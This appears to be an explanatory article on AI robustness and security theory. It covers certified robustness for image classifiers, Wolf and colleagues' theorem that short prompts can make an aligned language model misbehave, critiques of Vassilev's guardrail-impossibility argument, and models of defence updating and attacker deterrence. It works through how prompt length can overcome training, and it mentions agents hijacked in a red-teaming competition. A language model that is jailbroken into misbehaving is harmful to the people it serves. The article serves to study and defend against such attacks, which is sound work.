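Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues reported the 2025 results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They used an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, and trained the classifier on cases where this cleaning went badly wrong. They tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the 74% could be off by about nine points in either direction.

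*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, with certification almost ten times as fast. But its method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so its certificates seem only as reliable as that approximation.

The Lipschitz results are from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). They are much lower than the smoothing results at a radius of 1.0, but the certificates involve no sampling and no chance of error. Earlier Lipschitz networks had stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt still improved when scaled to about two billion weights, so the gap to smoothing may narrow.

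A model's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under known attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.5 in L2 distance, the best model on RobustBench withstands known attacks on 84.97% of images. The best certified accuracy among the methods that Hedayatnia and colleagues compared was 63.4%. These figures come from different models, so the gap reflects both real weaknesses and robustness that nobody has proved.

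### What a certificate leaves out

The certified changes are small. An ImageNet photograph typically enters a classifier as 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads a change of 1.16 evenly can alter each value by 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. RobustBench's usual test on ImageNet allows every value to change by up to 4 steps, an L2 distance of about 6. A sticker that turns ten values from black to white makes a change of 3.16, more than the largest radius in the table.

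A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong about all similar images. Certified accuracy leaves out such cases because testers know the correct labels, but the software in a car has no correct labels to check against. If someone has already put stickers on a stop sign, the car may calculate a valid certificate for "speed limit 50", because the certificate covers changes to the image with the stickers on it.

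Stability can even be the wrong goal. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had been proved to keep its answer under limited changes to an image. It kept its answer even when the changes made people see a different digit.

Wing also asks how a proof about one component "lifts" to the whole system. In a sign reader, other software crops the image before passing it to the classifier. If stickers or a gust of wind shift the crop by one pixel, the image may change by far more than the certified radius. A certificate for the classifier therefore doesn't protect the system unless somebody also limits what the earlier steps can do.

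### Behaviour that training makes rare

Certificates for language models are narrower still. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) mentions a method called erase-and-check, which certifies protection against certain prompt changes of limited size. The method works only if a safety filter recognises the original harmful request.

Other researchers have tried to prove that full protection is impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. It scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a behaviour such as politeness. Its main theorem uses four quantities.

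| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The weight of the badly behaved source before anyone enters a prompt |
| β | How clearly, at a minimum, each further sentence from the badly behaved source distinguishes it from the other |
| γ | A negative number that the badly behaved source's average score never exceeds, whatever the prompt |
| ε | How close to γ the attacker wants to bring the whole model's average score |

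If α is above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is at most about

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

Suppose β is 10, ε is 0.1 and α is about one in 500 million, so ln(1/α) is 20. The length is then (20 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 10, or about 2.4 sentences. If further training made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about 0.7 of a sentence more. A prompt acts as evidence about which source the text comes from, and each sentence multiplies the odds, so even a tiny α can grow quickly.

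The values in this example are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models. They also tested the theory on Llama 2, a model from 2023, using agreeableness as the behaviour. The theory predicted a change after about three sentences, and the model's behaviour changed at roughly that length. Because they could not extract the two sources from a real model, they used separately trained models as substitutes.

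The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely (α = 0). That is hard to achieve, because a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The other assumptions are easier to doubt. The badly behaved source has to stay bad whatever the prompt, and each new sentence has to keep supplying evidence however long the text becomes. The theorem also covers only the model itself, not separate filters that block prompts or replies, or limits on what an agent's accounts can do. Even under the theorem's assumptions, a better-trained model requires a longer prompt to make it misbehave, so Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory offer some protection.

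### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

A broader claim comes from the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every prompt that violates a policy, whatever technology the AI system uses. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors that decide which requests a system will handle. The argument adapts the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which deals with the length of computer programs:

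1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Take a number n and the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could verify this statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
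4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. A program shorter than n bits would then output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

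The argument is weak where it applies this result to guardrails. The result is that no checker can verify a certain statement about the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a guardrail has to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy. It can block a request for bomb-making instructions without any information about program lengths.

A guardrail that rejects every prompt stops all the forbidden ones. Nobody would want such a system, but it is a counterexample to the claim that no guardrail can stop every forbidden prompt. A more useful counterexample is an agent at the road authority that accepts only fifty fixed commands, all of which a person has checked. A convincing impossibility proof would therefore have to specify how many ordinary requests the guardrails must let through.

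Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length and so can receive only a finite number of prompts. Its proof has the same gap and a second one. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false. The checker is then right not to verify that statement, but Vassilev still counts this as a case where the theorem holds.

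The conclusion about guardrails may still be true. In the public competition that CAISI analysed, attackers hijacked agents based on each of the 13 models. This result is better evidence than the theorem because it concerns guardrails that actually let attacks through, although it covers only the systems tested.

### Does the case for constant updating follow?

*IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's paper in May 2026. NIST, where Vassilev works, presented it on 9 June as a mathematical reason to give up a "one and done" approach to security. Vassilev recommends that organisations constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails to block them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This approach gives up on invulnerability and relies on cost and resilience,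 the other two meanings of security.

The advice is sensible, but it would not follow from the theorem even if the theorem were right about guardrails. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem would apply to it too. Updating helps only if it makes successful prompts harder to find, and the theorem does not address how hard they are to find.

People rely on encryption even though an attacker could in principle guess the key to any message, because guessing a 128-bit key would take up to 2^128 attempts. AI models also differ in how hard they are to attack. The theorem would apply equally to all four models that FAR.AI tested, but the testers found two of them far easier to jailbreak than the other two. A buyer needs to know how hard an attack would be, and only testing can estimate that.

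### When updates can cover every attack

Majumdar and Chavan reply to Vassilev by letting the defence change over time. They accept for the sake of argument that every fixed defence misses some attack, but show that every attack may still eventually stop working. For example, suppose all possible attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the defence in week t stops attacks 1 to t. Each week's defence misses infinitely many attacks, but attack 500 fails from week 500 onwards.

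They then prove a stronger result for a finite attack surface, meaning a finite set of possible attacks. If the defence covers each attack at some point and no update undoes earlier protection, it eventually covers all of them at once. This follows because each attack has a date on which the defence first covers it, and a finite list of dates has a latest one. From that date the defence has no gaps on that surface, so it cannot be true that every available defence has a gap.

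A further theorem bounds how long this takes. Suppose there are N attacks, and each one that still works has a probability of at least ε of being found in each round of testing. If every repair works and lasts, the chance that any attack still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t, and the expected number of rounds needed is at most N/ε. For 1,000 attacks and ε = 0.01, the first formula gives at least a 95% chance that no attack still works after about 990 rounds.

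These numbers make the task look easier than it is, because the highest possible ε depends on how many attacks there are. If each round uncovers only one attack, the 1,000 attacks' chances of discovery in that round cannot add up to more than 100%, so they cannot all be 1%. The highest possible ε at the start is therefore 1/1,000. A prompt of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10^400 combinations. Even if only a tiny fraction of them are attacks, finding them one at a time would take too long to be feasible.

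Updating can therefore succeed only if each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan compare repairs that each stop one attack with repairs that each stop a whole family, when testing picks attacks at random. If there are 1,000 attacks and each needs its own repair, finding them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form ten equal families and one repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. Blocking only the exact wording of each reported jailbreak is close to the first case, while removing an agent's permission to send files to strangers is closer to the second.

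The assumptions about repairs are also hard to meet. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which later training disrupted a model's earlier safety training, so an update can undo old protection. New tools or longer prompts also make new attacks possible. If the range of possible attacks keeps growing without limit, the defence may eventually stop each one without ever stopping all those possible at the time. If developers learn of an attack only when a criminal uses it, the repair comes too late for the first victim.

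Majumdar and Chavan therefore also ask when an attacker would give up. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defender first pays for a rate m of finding weaknesses and a rate μ of repairing them after a successful attack. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend. In this model, the attacker makes no effort if

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

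where v is what the attacker gains per unit of time while the weakness remains usable, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds it, and c is what that effort costs. In an example with v = 4 and r = c = 1, the threshold is 4. A defender with m = μ = 1 suffers a successful attack half the time. Doubling both rates deters the attacker, and so does repairing four times as fast without finding any more weaknesses. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from real attacks. In practice, a defender may also find that deterrence costs more than the harm it would prevent.

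The model supports NIST's advice more directly than the theorem does, because it shows how updates and quick recovery can make an attack unprofitable. But it assumes that the attacker's gain depends on how long the weakness stays open. This assumption fits an attacker who uses a hijacked agent to send spam every day. An attacker who needs only a few seconds to copy an AI model's weights or a confidential plan loses little if the developer repairs the weakness the next morning. A restriction built into the system, such as CaMeL's control over where information can go, protects against such theft better than a fast repair does.
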